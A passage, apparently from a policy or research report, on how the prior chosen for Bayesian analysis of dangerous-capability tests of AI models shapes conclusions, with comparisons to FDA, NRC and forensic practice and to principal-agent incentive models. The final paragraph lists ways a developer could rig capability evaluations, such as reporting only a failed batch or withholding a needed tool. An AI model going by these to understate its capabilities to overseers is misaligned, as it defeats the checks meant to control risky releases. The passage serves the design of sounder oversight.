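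The range of priors tested has to include the ones people disagree about. Kher and colleagues compared five, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), on several benchmarks. On one benchmark, they estimated how many of 100 harmful requests a model refuses more than 95% of the time. With two answers per request, the average error was about 65 requests larger under the worst prior than under the best, and with five answers it was still about 60 larger. If a model refuses a request twice out of twice, Beta(1, 1) gives a 14% probability that the refusal rate is above 95%, while Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 82%.

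All five priors have a mean of 50%, so even this comparison leaves out the views of anyone who expected the model to refuse or to comply. A developer who chooses the range of priors after seeing the results can also leave out those that lead to unwelcome estimates.

### Reporting what holds under every prior

Some conclusions can hold under different priors even when the probability itself changes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence that various systems are conscious, meaning that they have subjective experience. Choosing a prior is especially hard in this case because no observation settles whether an AI system is conscious, so nobody can derive a prior from known cases.

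The model uses 206 observable indicators, such as whether a system has stable preferences, and interprets them through 13 perspectives on consciousness. It averages the results, weighting each perspective by how plausible experts find it. Every system starts with the same prior probability, one in six. Shiller and colleagues chose that value partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they do not claim it is correct.

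| System | Probability of consciousness from a prior of one in six | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 |
| Leading language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 0.6% | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues repeated their analysis with prior means from 10% to 90%. The probabilities changed a great deal, but the order of the systems stayed the same. With one exception, the evidence also moved each estimate in the same direction whichever prior mean was used. Under one perspective, the evidence slightly favoured consciousness in language models when the prior was uniform, but counted against it when the prior was more concentrated around the same 50% mean. The researchers therefore tentatively endorse the comparisons, but warn readers against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious.

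Part of this stability follows from Bayes' theorem. With a fixed likelihood ratio, every prior moves in the same direction, and systems that start with the same prior end in the same order whatever that prior is. The test was more informative for the averages across perspectives, where changing the prior can reverse the direction. For example, suppose two equally weighted perspectives have likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.1. The average of their updated probabilities is 34% for a prior of one in six, which is a rise, and 66% for a prior of five in six, which is a fall.

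Varying the prior does not test the likelihoods. When Shiller and colleagues used fewer categories for the strength of the evidence, the estimates still moved in the same directions, but some moved much less. Under one well-known theory, the estimated probability that humans are conscious fell from about 80% to about 40%.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could report results in the same way. If one model succeeds in three of ten attempts and another in none of ten, the first will rank higher under any Beta prior used for both. That ranking could help evaluators decide which model to investigate further, but it cannot show whether either has crossed a capability threshold, because that depends on how high its success rate is.

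### Working backwards from the conclusion

Readers can also start from a published conclusion and work out which prior it requires. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1950.

Suppose a developer reports ten failures in ten attempts and 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. With a Beta(1, b) prior, that confidence requires b + 10 to be at least 299, so b must be at least 289. But Beta(1, 289) already gives the claim a probability of 94.5% before any tests, so the ten failures added only about half a percentage point.

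| Failures observed | Prior needed for 95% | Probability of the claim before testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(1, 289) | 94.5% |
| 100 | Beta(1, 199) | 86.5% |
| 200 | Beta(1, 99) | 63.0% |
| 298 | Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% |

The calculation is especially useful when a developer has not published a prior. If the developer puts the probability of a capability below 5% after a null result, and the test had a 60% chance of detecting it, the developer's prior must have been 11.6% or lower. Outsiders can then ask what justified that prior.

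How much the tests seem to contribute to an estimate depends on the kind of prior assumed. Suppose a developer gives a 50% probability that the system cannot do the attack at all and a 50% probability that it succeeds half the time. Ten failures then raise the probability that the success rate is below 1% from 50% to 99.9%. This estimate seems to come almost entirely from the tests, but only because the developer had already ruled out success rates such as 2% and 5%.

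Good also used the method before any data existed. In his example, a person claims to have extrasensory perception and guesses random digits. Each correct guess multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by ten, so a sceptic who would be convinced by 20 correct guesses in a row must already give the claim odds better than 1 in 10^20.

Evaluators can question their own sceptic in the same way. If three successes in ten attempts would convince the sceptic that the success rate is probably above 10%, then b can be at most 26 in a Beta(1, b) prior, so Beta(1, 99) does not describe the sceptic's beliefs.

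Held and colleagues report that some statisticians reject the method because analysts could cheat by choosing whichever prior produces the conclusion they want. That is a good reason not to set priors this way, but readers who use the method to examine someone else's conclusion don't choose the prior. They still have to decide whether the prior they find is plausible. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) suggests checking whether the prior conflicts with the data, but that check won't help after a null result. For example, Beta(1, 289) passes easily because it gives ten failures in ten attempts a probability of 96.7%.

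### Scoring priors over several models

If evaluators record their priors before each test, they can later see whose were most accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can compare Brier scores (the mean squared error of the forecasts), where lower is better.

Suppose one analyst gives each of the next five frontier models a 10% chance of crossing a threshold, and another gives each a 40% chance.

| Models that cross | Score of the 10% analyst | Score of the 40% analyst |
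|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Two of five | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The result for a single model determines which analyst looks better. If 40% were the right probability and the models were independent, the 10% analyst would still look better 34% of the time. With 50 models, that would fall to about 1%. But few developers release frontier models, and models from the same developer share data and methods, so 50 models would provide less evidence than 50 independent tests. By the time evaluators had enough models, the early results might also be a poor guide to new systems.

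A more basic problem is that evaluators often never learn the outcome, since a null result may leave it unclear whether the model had the capability. Evaluators can instead score predictions of test results, as METR did with held-out tasks, which gives them many more outcomes to check. But people who predict test results well can still predict harm poorly, and the errors can run in opposite directions. Experts who underestimated models' benchmark scores, for example, overestimated how much the models would help novices.

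### When the prior and the test share an error

Suppose five earlier models each failed ten attempts at an attack because the test software never gave them a tool they needed. An analyst updates a Jeffreys prior on those 50 failures and uses the result, Beta(0.5, 50.5), as the prior for the next model. Under this prior, the next model has a 91% chance of failing all ten attempts with the same software, and the model does fail all ten.

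A prior based on past failures would pass every check. Experts who have seen only failures would find its simulated results plausible, and the new results would not conflict with it. Other priors based on the same history would also give a low success rate. The analyst would score well for predicting the failures, while a colleague who suspected a hidden capability would score badly.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that a wrong statistical model can pass predictive checks, and that analysts often need to collect more data to find the fault. Repeating the same runs would not be enough here. Finding the fault requires a different test, such as having another team use its own tools or running the same software on a system already known to be capable. If another team supplied the missing tool and the newest model then succeeded in three attempts out of ten, the 60 earlier failures would be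 evidence about the software rather than the models.

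## How do other regulated fields settle the choice of prior?

A developer that chooses its own prior may be the least likely to notice an error such as the missing tool. Medicine, nuclear power and forensic science all have arrangements that stop the party with the most at stake from choosing the prior alone.

| | Medicine | Nuclear power | Forensic science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the prior | The company proposes it and the regulator agrees | A public body publishes it | The court, usually without stating a number |
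| When | Before the clinical trial | Before a plant adds its own records | While hearing the case |
| Who can challenge it | The regulator's staff and outside advisers | Plant analysts, peer reviewers and the regulator | Lawyers for either side, and appeal courts |
| What happens if it proves wrong | The earlier data may lose weight, and the regulator can request a new analysis | Analysts look for the cause, and later editions revise the figures | An appeal court can order a retrial, but there may be no recorded prior to check |

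### Medicine: the company proposes and the regulator agrees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. Companies usually support their applications with significance tests, but they can also use a prior based on earlier studies, which sometimes allows them to run a smaller clinical trial.

The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) is final. The FDA published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* in January 2026 as a draft for public comment. Neither is legally binding.

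Under both, the company writes the prior into its plan before the clinical trial begins. In 2010 the FDA explained that the company and the agency need to agree on a prior in advance, often over several meetings, because different priors can lead to different decisions. Changing the prior later may undermine the results. The agency's outside advisers may still question an agreed prior, and the FDA warned that they are more likely to object to one based on expert opinion than to one based on data.

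In its 2026 draft, the FDA goes further on how companies should justify a prior. It wants them to set rules for including earlier studies before they search for any, and to describe every source they left out and why. They should also look for evidence that the treatment doesn't work. The FDA sees an advantage in deciding how to use an earlier study before anyone knows its results, where possible. This is stricter than only fixing the prior before the new test, which still lets an analyst who knows the old results choose the favourable ones.

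Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that under the draft, companies may use Bayesian methods but must define success, justify their priors and work out in advance how the trial design would perform.

### How much weight can earlier data keep?

Suppose a company has tested a drug on thousands of adults and now wants approval for children. The FDA points out that the adult results alone would often meet the standard for success, so a small trial in children could hardly change the conclusion. It therefore expects companies to discount the earlier data by counting each earlier patient for less than a new one.

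The simplest method multiplies the counts from earlier results by a fixed factor. If 20 of 100 earlier patients recovered and the factor is 0.2, the prior gains 4 successes and 16 failures. Other methods, including the mixtures of priors described earlier, give old data less weight when they disagree with the new. The FDA notes that these methods offer more protection but require choosing more settings, such as how quickly the weight should fall.

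In 2010 the FDA suggested two ways to tell whether a prior is too strong. One is to calculate the probability that it gives to the company's claim before the clinical trial, which should be lower than the probability required for success. The other is to calculate how many patients the prior in effect adds:

patients borrowed = n × (V₁/V₂) − n

Here n is the number of new patients, V₁ is the posterior variance under a noninformative prior, and V₂ is the posterior variance under the proposed prior. If the number of patients borrowed is larger than n, the prior may be too strong.

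The table applies both checks to the claim that an AI system succeeds in fewer than 1% of attacks. It uses the uniform prior for V₁.

| Prior | Probability of the claim before testing | Attempts borrowed after no successes in ten | After three successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 99) | 63.0% | 714 | 531 |
| Beta(0.02, 1.98) | 93.0% | 449 | 2 |

The Beta(0.02, 1.98) prior looked weak because its concentration was only 2, but after ten failures it counts as 449 additional attempts under the FDA's formula. It also gives the claim a prior probability just below a 95% standard. The number of attempts borrowed depends heavily on the results, which is a good reason to follow the FDA's 2026 advice and report such figures for the whole range of plausible outcomes.

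Companies also simulate their clinical trials. In 2010 the FDA recommended simulating a device that only just fails to deserve approval and counting how often it would pass, which gives the false-positive rate. The agency may accept a higher rate than usual if it trusts the earlier data, but it decides this case by case.

The 2026 draft is more flexible. It allows a company using earlier data to exceed the usual 2.5% false-positive rate if the FDA agrees. The company then averages the design's performance over a range of possible treatment effects. The FDA argues that the false-positive rate is a poor measure of how much a prior contributes, partly because the rate is calculated as if the treatment had no effect, when the prior assumes it has one.

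As with simulated capability tests, averaging simulated drug trials over an optimistic prior could hide how often an ineffective drug would pass. The FDA therefore asks for simulations that include pessimistic assumptions and drugs with no effect.

### A product approved with borrowed results

Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool, helps prevent repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. According to an FDA briefing document (2022), the manufacturer, Rebiotix, originally planned two clinical trials of about 300 patients each. But in 2013 the FDA had started to let doctors give stool transplants outside clinical trials, and Rebiotix had trouble recruiting patients.

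Rebiotix proposed running one large clinical trial and combining its results with those of an earlier, smaller one. The FDA agreed because both trials tested the same product and had similar designs. The analysis used a hierarchical model, which would give the earlier results less weight if they differed from the new ones.

| | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
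| Earlier clinical trial | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points |
| New clinical trial | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points |
| Model's estimate from both | 71% | 57% | 13 points |

The FDA had decided that a posterior probability of about 99.93% that Rebyota was better than placebo would count as much as two successful clinical trials, and about 97.5% would count as much as one. The model's estimate was 99.1%, which met only the lower standard.

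With uniform priors and only the new patients, the probability would have been about 92%, below both standards. The result met the lower standard only because the analysis included the earlier data.

Most of the increase in the estimated benefit came from the placebo group. Placebo patients in the earlier trial had done much worse, and including them lowered the estimated success rate without treatment from 62% to 57%. If the two trials' placebo groups were similar, a gap this large between them would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The gap may reflect a difference in the patients. The earlier trial generally required at least two recurrences and the new one only one, and each recurrence makes another more likely.

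If so, a fairer approach would be to combine the two differences between treatment and placebo instead of the success rates in each group. A rough calculation then gives a benefit of 11.6 percentage points and a 98.4% probability that Rebyota works better than placebo, which still meets the lower standard. But this conclusion depends on a judgement about how much weight to give the 82 patients in the earlier trial. At half weight, the probability falls to 96.4%, which is below the standard.

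Rebiotix also discovered that the version of the borrowed data used to plan the analysis had wrongly left out six patients who were assigned to a group but never treated. It kept to the plan and reported the result with the faulty data, then repeated the analysis with the corrected data as a check. The FDA also asked for a new analysis that defined the patient groups in the same way for both clinical trials, which raised the main result from 98.6% to 99.1%. The prior information therefore changed in the company's favour after the results were known, although the regulator had asked for the change. Every version of the analysis met the lower standard but not the higher one.

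The FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the evidence supported Rebyota's effectiveness. *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (FDA, 2022) records that some worried about how robust the statistics were, while others found the results persuasive enough given the seriousness of the disease and the difficulty of recruiting patients. They broadly agreed that further monitoring would be critical if the FDA approved Rebyota, which it did in 2022.

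### Nuclear power: a public body publishes the prior

Pumps, valves and emergency generators in nuclear plants rarely fail, so one plant's records may contain no failures of a particular kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore publishes industry-wide averages. Its main collection, *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007), covers component failures and the events that can start an accident.

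The NRC's 2003 handbook on parameter estimation explains how a plant can use an industry-wide distribution as its prior and update it with its own records. The prior is typically a beta distribution for the probability that equipment fails to start and a gamma distribution for the rate of failures per hour of running. Where the data allow, analysts use empirical Bayes to fit the prior to the differences between plants. Some of the records come from a database run by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so no single plant controls the prior even though the plants supply the data.

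To take round figures, suppose that the industry average for an emergency generator is one failure in 200 attempts to start, expressed as Beta(1, 199). One plant has started its generator 50 times without a failure. The update is

Beta(1, 199) becomes Beta(1, 249)

| | Average failure probability | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry prior | 0.50% | 1.49% |
| After 50 starts without a failure | 0.40% | 1.20% |
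| The plant's 50 starts alone, by significance test | – | 5.8% |

The prior has 80% of the weight in the plant's new average. Mathematically, it closely resembles the sceptical prior that outweighed the evidence from the ten failed cyberattacks. It is easier to defend because it summarises how similar generators have performed at many plants.

A plant may still be unusual. Under this prior, the chance of three or more failures in 50 starts is 0.8%. After exactly three failures, the updated average would be only 1.6%, although the plant had failed in 6% of its starts. O'Reilly's *Generic Failure Data* reports that Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), who prepared the third update of the NRC's figures, caution analysts to check whether the prior and the plant's data are consistent.

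The NRC's handbook also describes a wider prior that keeps the industry average but counts only as much as data containing about half a failure. In this example, it would be Beta(0.5, 99.5), and three failures in 50 starts would raise its average to 2.3%. An analyst could use it for a plant that might differ from the rest, but would still need to find out why the generator kept failing.

The averages also go out of date. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* says that performance has generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s, so the figures need regular updates. The 2007 collection used data up to 2002, and the third update extends to 2020. When equipment is improving, an old prior overstates the danger, whereas an old prior for AI models usually understates it.

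Accurate priors for individual components are not enough if several can fail together. Suppose a plant has two generators, each with a 0.5% chance of failing to start. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.0025%. If 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is about 0.027%, or about eleven times as high. Slides from PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, list separate NRC estimates for these common-cause failures. Evaluators who assign independent priors to the stages of a cyberattack make the same kind of mistake as an analyst who ignores shared causes of generator failure.

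To calculate the probability of a reactor accident, analysts use the industry averages in a model of how component failures combine. If the model is wrong, the result can be wrong even when every component's prior is right. Peer reviewers and NRC staff can question both the model and the priors when a plant relies on them for a regulatory decision.

### Forensic science: the expert leaves the prior to the court

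Suppose a forensic scientist finds that glass on a suspect's jacket matches a broken window. The probability that the suspect broke the window also depends on witnesses, alibis and other evidence that the scientist is not there to judge. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes therefore recommended in a 2015 guideline that experts report only how strongly their findings support one account over another.

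The scientist starts with at least two competing accounts, usually one from each side, and estimates the likelihood ratio between them. In the guideline's example of a verbal scale, a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support" and one above a million is "extremely strong support".

The court has to combine the likelihood ratio with the rest of the evidence. If the other evidence puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 against the suspect having broken the window, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that he broke it to only 9%. If the other evidence puts the probability at 50%, the same ratio raises it to 99.9%. An expert who testified that there was a 99.9% chance of guilt would be assuming a prior probability of 50% without saying so.

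Courts rarely put a number on the prior. In *R v Adams*, an English rape case from the 1990s, a statistician for the defence showed jurors how to assign probabilities to the other evidence and combine them with a DNA match using Bayes' theorem. The Court of Appeal disapproved and said jurors should weigh evidence using common sense. Leaving the weighing to jurors keeps the expert from choosing the prior, but then nobody can check what prior a jury used or how it combined the evidence.

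An expert who leaves out the prior still has to make other judgements. The likelihood ratio for a DNA match is much lower if the alternative suspect is the defendant's brother instead of an unrelated man. The expert also needs evidence about how common a feature is. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal overturned a murder conviction partly because a footwear expert had calculated likelihood ratios from uncertain figures. The European guideline allows experts to rely on their own experience when data are limited, but they have to disclose it.

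AI evaluators would face a further difficulty, because a likelihood ratio for a claim such as "below 1%" still depends on a prior, as the ten failed attacks showed. To leave the prior to others, evaluators would have to report a likelihood ratio that compares two specific success rates.

### The 50% prior in paternity tests

Paternity testing is an exception to the usual division of labour, because laboratories often supply the prior themselves. They first calculate a paternity index, which is the likelihood ratio between the tested man being the father and an unrelated man being the father. They then assume a 50% prior, so that

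probability of paternity = index / (index + 1)

The convention of using a 50% prior in paternity testing is convenient because two laboratories with the same genetic results will report the same probability. But a 50% prior is a claim about the non-genetic evidence, even though people often defend it as neutral between the mother's account and the man's. The prior stays the same whether the man lived with the mother or was in another country when she conceived.

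Two American criminal cases show how much the choice of prior matters when evidence is weak and when it is strong. In *State v. Spann*, New Jersey prosecutors accused a jail officer of fathering an inmate's child, which would have proved illegal sexual contact. The paternity index was 28. In *State v. Skipper*, a Connecticut sexual assault case, the index was 3,496.

| Prior probability of paternity | With an index of 28 | With an index of 3,496 |
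|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.0% | 97.2% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 96.6% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.997% |

The expert in *Spann* told the jury that the probability was 96.55% and presented the 50% prior as neutral. In 1993, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the reversal of the conviction. It wanted jurors to understand that they could start from a different prior and to see how that would change the probability, as a table like this one shows.

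In *Skipper* (1994), the Connecticut Supreme Court objected more fundamentally, ruling that a 50% prior was incompatible with the presumption of innocence, even though a much lower prior would have made little difference to the probability of paternity in that case. The court recognised that a prior of zero would make any genetic evidence useless, and concluded that jurors in a criminal case should not hear a probability of paternity, though they could still hear the paternity index.

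Modern DNA tests often give a paternity index in the thousands or millions, so the 50% prior now does less harm in most cases. Surveys by AABB, which accredits American laboratories, have typically found that 25% to 30% of tested men were not the father, so a 50% prior is somewhat cautious for an ordinary case. The surveys don't justify using it in a criminal case, where the men tested and the reasons for testing them may be very different.

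### What AI evaluation lacks

The nuclear arrangement depends on long failure records. About a hundred American reactors have used similar equipment for decades, and operators know when a generator fails to start. AI evaluators can't be sure that a null result means a capability is absent, so even a large collection of past evaluations might not show how often dangerous capabilities were present.

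In both medicine and nuclear power, basing a prior on earlier data depends on products staying similar. The FDA said earlier data on medical devices can be a good guide partly because devices often change only slightly between versions and their effects are usually physical and local. AI models change far more between versions, and an evaluator who discounts old results for this reason may have little data left to inform the prior.

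Paternity laboratories handle many similar cases, so they can compare a conventional prior with how often tested men turn out to be fathers. Frontier models are too few and too closely related to provide a similar base rate for crossing a given capability threshold.

AI evaluators have many repeated results on short tasks that are cheap to run, and they can use these to set priors for similar tasks. For severe capabilities, the situation is closer to Rebyota's, where there was a little earlier evidence and it was hard to judge how much it should count. But Rebiotix gave patients the same product in both clinical trials, whereas AI evaluators usually have to borrow evidence from tests of a different model.

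## Should an independent body fix the prior before testing?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an independent body to fix priors for dangerous AI capabilities before testing. The closest may be a scheme by Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, which assigns a risk prior to each of an AI system's data, hardware and model before deployment, then updates these priors using the system's behavior. They compare the priors to the ratings a board gives films, but leave open how to construct them.

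Most of the arguments here are therefore analogies with other fields. The designs draw on medicine, nuclear power and forensic science, and the models of developers' incentives come from drug regulation. Work on AI itself covers related questions, such as who should audit developers and who should pay the auditors.

### Whose uncertainty should the prior express?

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AI agents that pursue the wrong goal, and they base the prior on the beliefs of the designer or a third party. Earlier work on such agents often uses the agent's own initial beliefs. Marklund and colleagues object that the designer gives the agent those beliefs, so an evaluator has to judge them and cannot also use them as the standard.

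A similar argument applies to developers, although Marklund and colleagues do not make it. A developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability depends partly on the developer's prior. A regulator that must act on the result needs a probability that reflects its own uncertainty. The developer's prior is still useful evidence, because the developer knows things the regulator doesn't, but the regulator should examine it before relying on it.

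### Four designs and ten failures

Suppose a new model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack. As before, the model counts as dangerous if its success rate is above 1%, and the developer may release it without extra safeguards only if the probability that it is dangerous is 5% or less. The table shows what could happen under four designs, assuming the attempts are independent and elicitation is adequate.

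| Design | Example of a prior | Probability of danger after ten failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and discloses | Beta(0.02, 1.98) | 3.4% | Release |
| The developer proposes and a reviewer agrees in advance | Beta(1, 34) | 64.3% | Restrict |
| An independent body publishes a range | Uniform to Beta(1, 99) | 33.4% to 89.5% | Restrict |
| The evaluator reports the evidence and the regulator supplies the prior | Even odds on rates of 0.1% and 1% | 47.7% | Restrict |

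These priors are only examples. A scrupulous developer might choose the uniform prior, and a regulator under political pressure might choose a very low one. The design determines who can bias the result and who can stop them.

If the developer chooses the prior and discloses it, outsiders can work out that Beta(0.02, 1.98) gave the model a 93.0% chance of being safe before the test. They can criticise the release but not prevent it. Disclosure takes little effort, though, and would improve on the verbal judgements developers usually give.

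Agreeing on the prior in advance resembles the way safety cases work in other industries. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe that process in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The developer writes the argument, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe. A reviewer might reject Beta(0.02, 1.98) and insist on Beta(1, 34), the prior fitted earlier to an expert's estimates. The main benefit would be that both sides could calculate before the test that, under that prior, no result from ten attempts would clear the model, and that clearing it would take 265 failures in a row. But the reviewer has to negotiate with a developer who knows more. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge critics who say that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to review well.

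Publishing a range of priors holds all developers to the same standard and lets them plan ahead. Here every prior in the range leads to the same decision, so nobody has to choose between them. If the body added Beta(0.02, 1.98), the estimates would run from 3.4% to 89.5%, and the decision would depend on the prior. The body would therefore need a rule for cases where the estimates fall on both sides of the 5% cut-off, such as restricting the model until further tests bring every estimate below 5%.

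An evaluator who reports only the strength of the evidence would give likelihood ratios between stated success rates. Ten failures favour a rate of 0.1% over 30% by 35 to 1, over 10% by 2.8 to 1, and over 1% by only 1.09 to 1. They are therefore strong evidence against a 30% rate but barely help distinguish 0.1% from 1%. The regulator still needs a prior, however, and it is hard to check if officials never write it down.

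### Why the developer should not choose alone

A developer gains from a low prior because it can release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions. This incentive can influence even a developer acting in good faith, because several priors are defensible and people naturally find the convenient one persuasive.

Putting the probability of danger at 5% takes 298 failures under the uniform prior, 191 under the Jeffreys prior, 147 under Kerman's prior and 200 under the sceptical Beta(1, 99). A developer who may choose among these priors after the results arrive therefore needs only 147. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail 147 times in a row 23% of the time, compared with 5% for 298 failures. Such a model is therefore more than four times as likely to pass if the developer chooses afterwards than if the uniform prior is fixed in advance, even though each of the four priors is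 defensible.

*agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a company deploying an agent could choose a definition of loss or a safety margin that favours approval. It proposes declaring the specification and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. This would work for priors too, but a developer could still choose a low prior before the test unless someone else had a say in the choice.

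The developer also knows more about the model than any reviewer. It may have seen the model succeed in an internal test, or know that the training data included similar attacks. A regulator cannot rely on what the developer says it believes, because the developer gains by saying that the model is safe.

### How a rule can make a developer's beliefs show

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts with a drug company that knows whether its drug works. The company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, which gives a useless drug a 5% chance of approval and an effective one an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average, so it does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial.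 If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

The test deters such bluffing only if

(chance that a bad product passes) × (value of passing) ≤ cost of the test

The rule also applies to AI if a regulator requires a model to fail a certain number of times in a row before release. The table shows the expected gain from taking the test for a developer who knows that its model has a 1% success rate. For simplicity, we assume the test costs $10 million whatever its length.

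| Failures required | Chance that the model passes | Expected gain if release is worth $100 million | Expected gain if release is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | $80 million | $894 million |
| 299 | 5.0% | −$5 million | $40 million |
| 528 | 0.5% | −$9.5 million | −$5 million |

A developer may not know the truth about its model either. In Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, the company has only a private prior, and the regulator learns about that prior from whether the company pays for the test. Write C for the cost, R for the value of passing, and τ for the highest probability that a dangerous model passes. The argument has three steps:

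1. The developer pays only if it expects to at least break even, so it must give itself a chance of at least C/R of passing.
2. By its own prior, the probability that the model is dangerous and also passes is at most τ.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that a model is dangerous once it has passed, which is at most τR/C.

Suppose the regulator requires 528 failures and release is worth $100 million. A developer who pays for the test must believe its model has at least a 10% chance of passing. The chance of 528 failures in a row is 0.2% under the uniform prior and 6.0% under Beta(1, 34), so a developer with either prior would not pay. Under the sceptical Beta(1, 99) it is 15.8%, so a developer with that prior would pay. If a developer claims to hold the sceptical prior but refuses the test, the regulator has reason to doubt the claim. If a developer pays and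 its model passes, the regulator can infer, without seeing the developer's prior, that it implies a probability of danger of 5% or less. With only ten failures required, the formula gives a limit of 904% on that probability, so paying for the test would reveal nothing useful.

A developer can sincerely hold a bad prior, and the 5% limit would then be wrong too. Bates and colleagues have a second result that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If a group of companies at least breaks even on its tests, false approvals can make up at most τR/C of its approvals, on average. That is reassuring for an industry with hundreds of products, but with only a handful of frontier developers, it could take years to find out whether they were breaking even.

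The value of release matters even more. In their analysis of American drug approval, Bates and colleagues assumed that the final trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials deterred companies from submitting a placebo when approval was worth $1 billion or $10 billion, but not $100 billion. An AI regulator would therefore have to make tests stricter as models became more profitable. In these economic models, a company that skips the test earns nothing. That is true for drugs because the law requires approval, but AI developers can generally release a model without it.

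In these models, as in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), the regulator declares the test before the company decides whether to take it. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the approach to companies that can stop testing whenever the results look good. If the company collects a single reward when it stops, it never profits on average from bluffing as long as the reward is at most the cost of testing multiplied by a suitable measure of the evidence, such as the likelihood ratio between success rates of 0.1% and 1%. After ten failures that ratio is 1.09, so a $10 million test would justify access worth at most $10.9 million. At the same testing cost, a release worth $100 million would take 255 failures, and one worth $1 billion would take 509.

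### What a fixed prior could get wrong

An outside body would probably choose worse priors if it ignored what developers know about how they trained a model, how earlier versions performed and which tools help it most. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according even to a Fortune (2026) article in favour of independent verification. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that regulations set in advance require policymakers to identify the right precautions early, while AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective ones.

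The body could instead ask developers for their evidence in confidence, and let them record a dissenting prior before the test. The official prior would govern the decision, but both would appear in the report. The body could then learn which predicted better, although this would be slow. If the official prior is Beta(1, 34) and the developer's is Beta(1, 99), ten failures favour the developer's prior by only 1.2 to 1. Even if ten unrelated models each failed ten times, the combined ratio would be about 5 to 1. A developer who didn't want to wait could pay for a longer test, which it should expect a better chance of passing under its own prior.

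Priors also go out of date quickly, as the results of the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. The body can therefore publish a rule for changing the prior along with the prior itself. Banerjee and Raju use a model of how risk changes to turn each posterior into the next prior. In their simplest version, the distribution is a bell curve, and each step can shift its mean and add to its variance.

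For example, suppose the log-odds of success for the current model have a mean equivalent to a 1% success rate and a standard deviation of 1. The central 95% of the distribution covers success rates from 0.14% to 6.7%. If the body adds 1 to both the mean and the variance for each new generation, the next model's prior is centred on 2.7%, with a 95% range from 0.17% to 30%. Someone still has to choose those additions, but everyone can see them before the results arrive. The body should also set an expiry date and say which events require an earlier revision, such as a rival model completing the same attack.

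Reviewers also have biases and interests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, found that the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study acknowledges that biases may have inflated these judgements, which agreed with forecasting platforms only to within an order of magnitude. A tenfold error in the prior can change a decision. For example, if a test has a 60% chance of detecting a capability, a null result lowers a 50% prior to 28.6%, which is above the 5% cut-off, but lowers a 5% prior to 2.1%, which is below it.

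Regulators may lean towards high priors because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for a delayed product. Evaluators who depend on developers for access and fees may lean towards low ones. Publishing a range of priors, with written reasons and dissents, would make both biases easier to spot. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports an emerging view that the field needs several risk models instead of one. Estimates deserve more confidence when models with different assumptions agree on them, and any disagreement shows which assumptions matter. The same is true of priors from several reviewers.

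Rules about funding would help too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls them. A funder could see a judgement before publication only if it was the organisation being judged, and the body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund took part within two years. This body would not evaluate models, but a body that set priors could adopt the same rules.

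A developer can also manipulate the tests without changing the prior. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a batch of ten attempts has a 35% chance of containing no successes. A developer that runs five batches has an 88% chance of getting at least one with no successes, and could report only that one. It could also make failure more likely by choosing a task that needs a tool the model lacks, or by setting a low limit on computing time.

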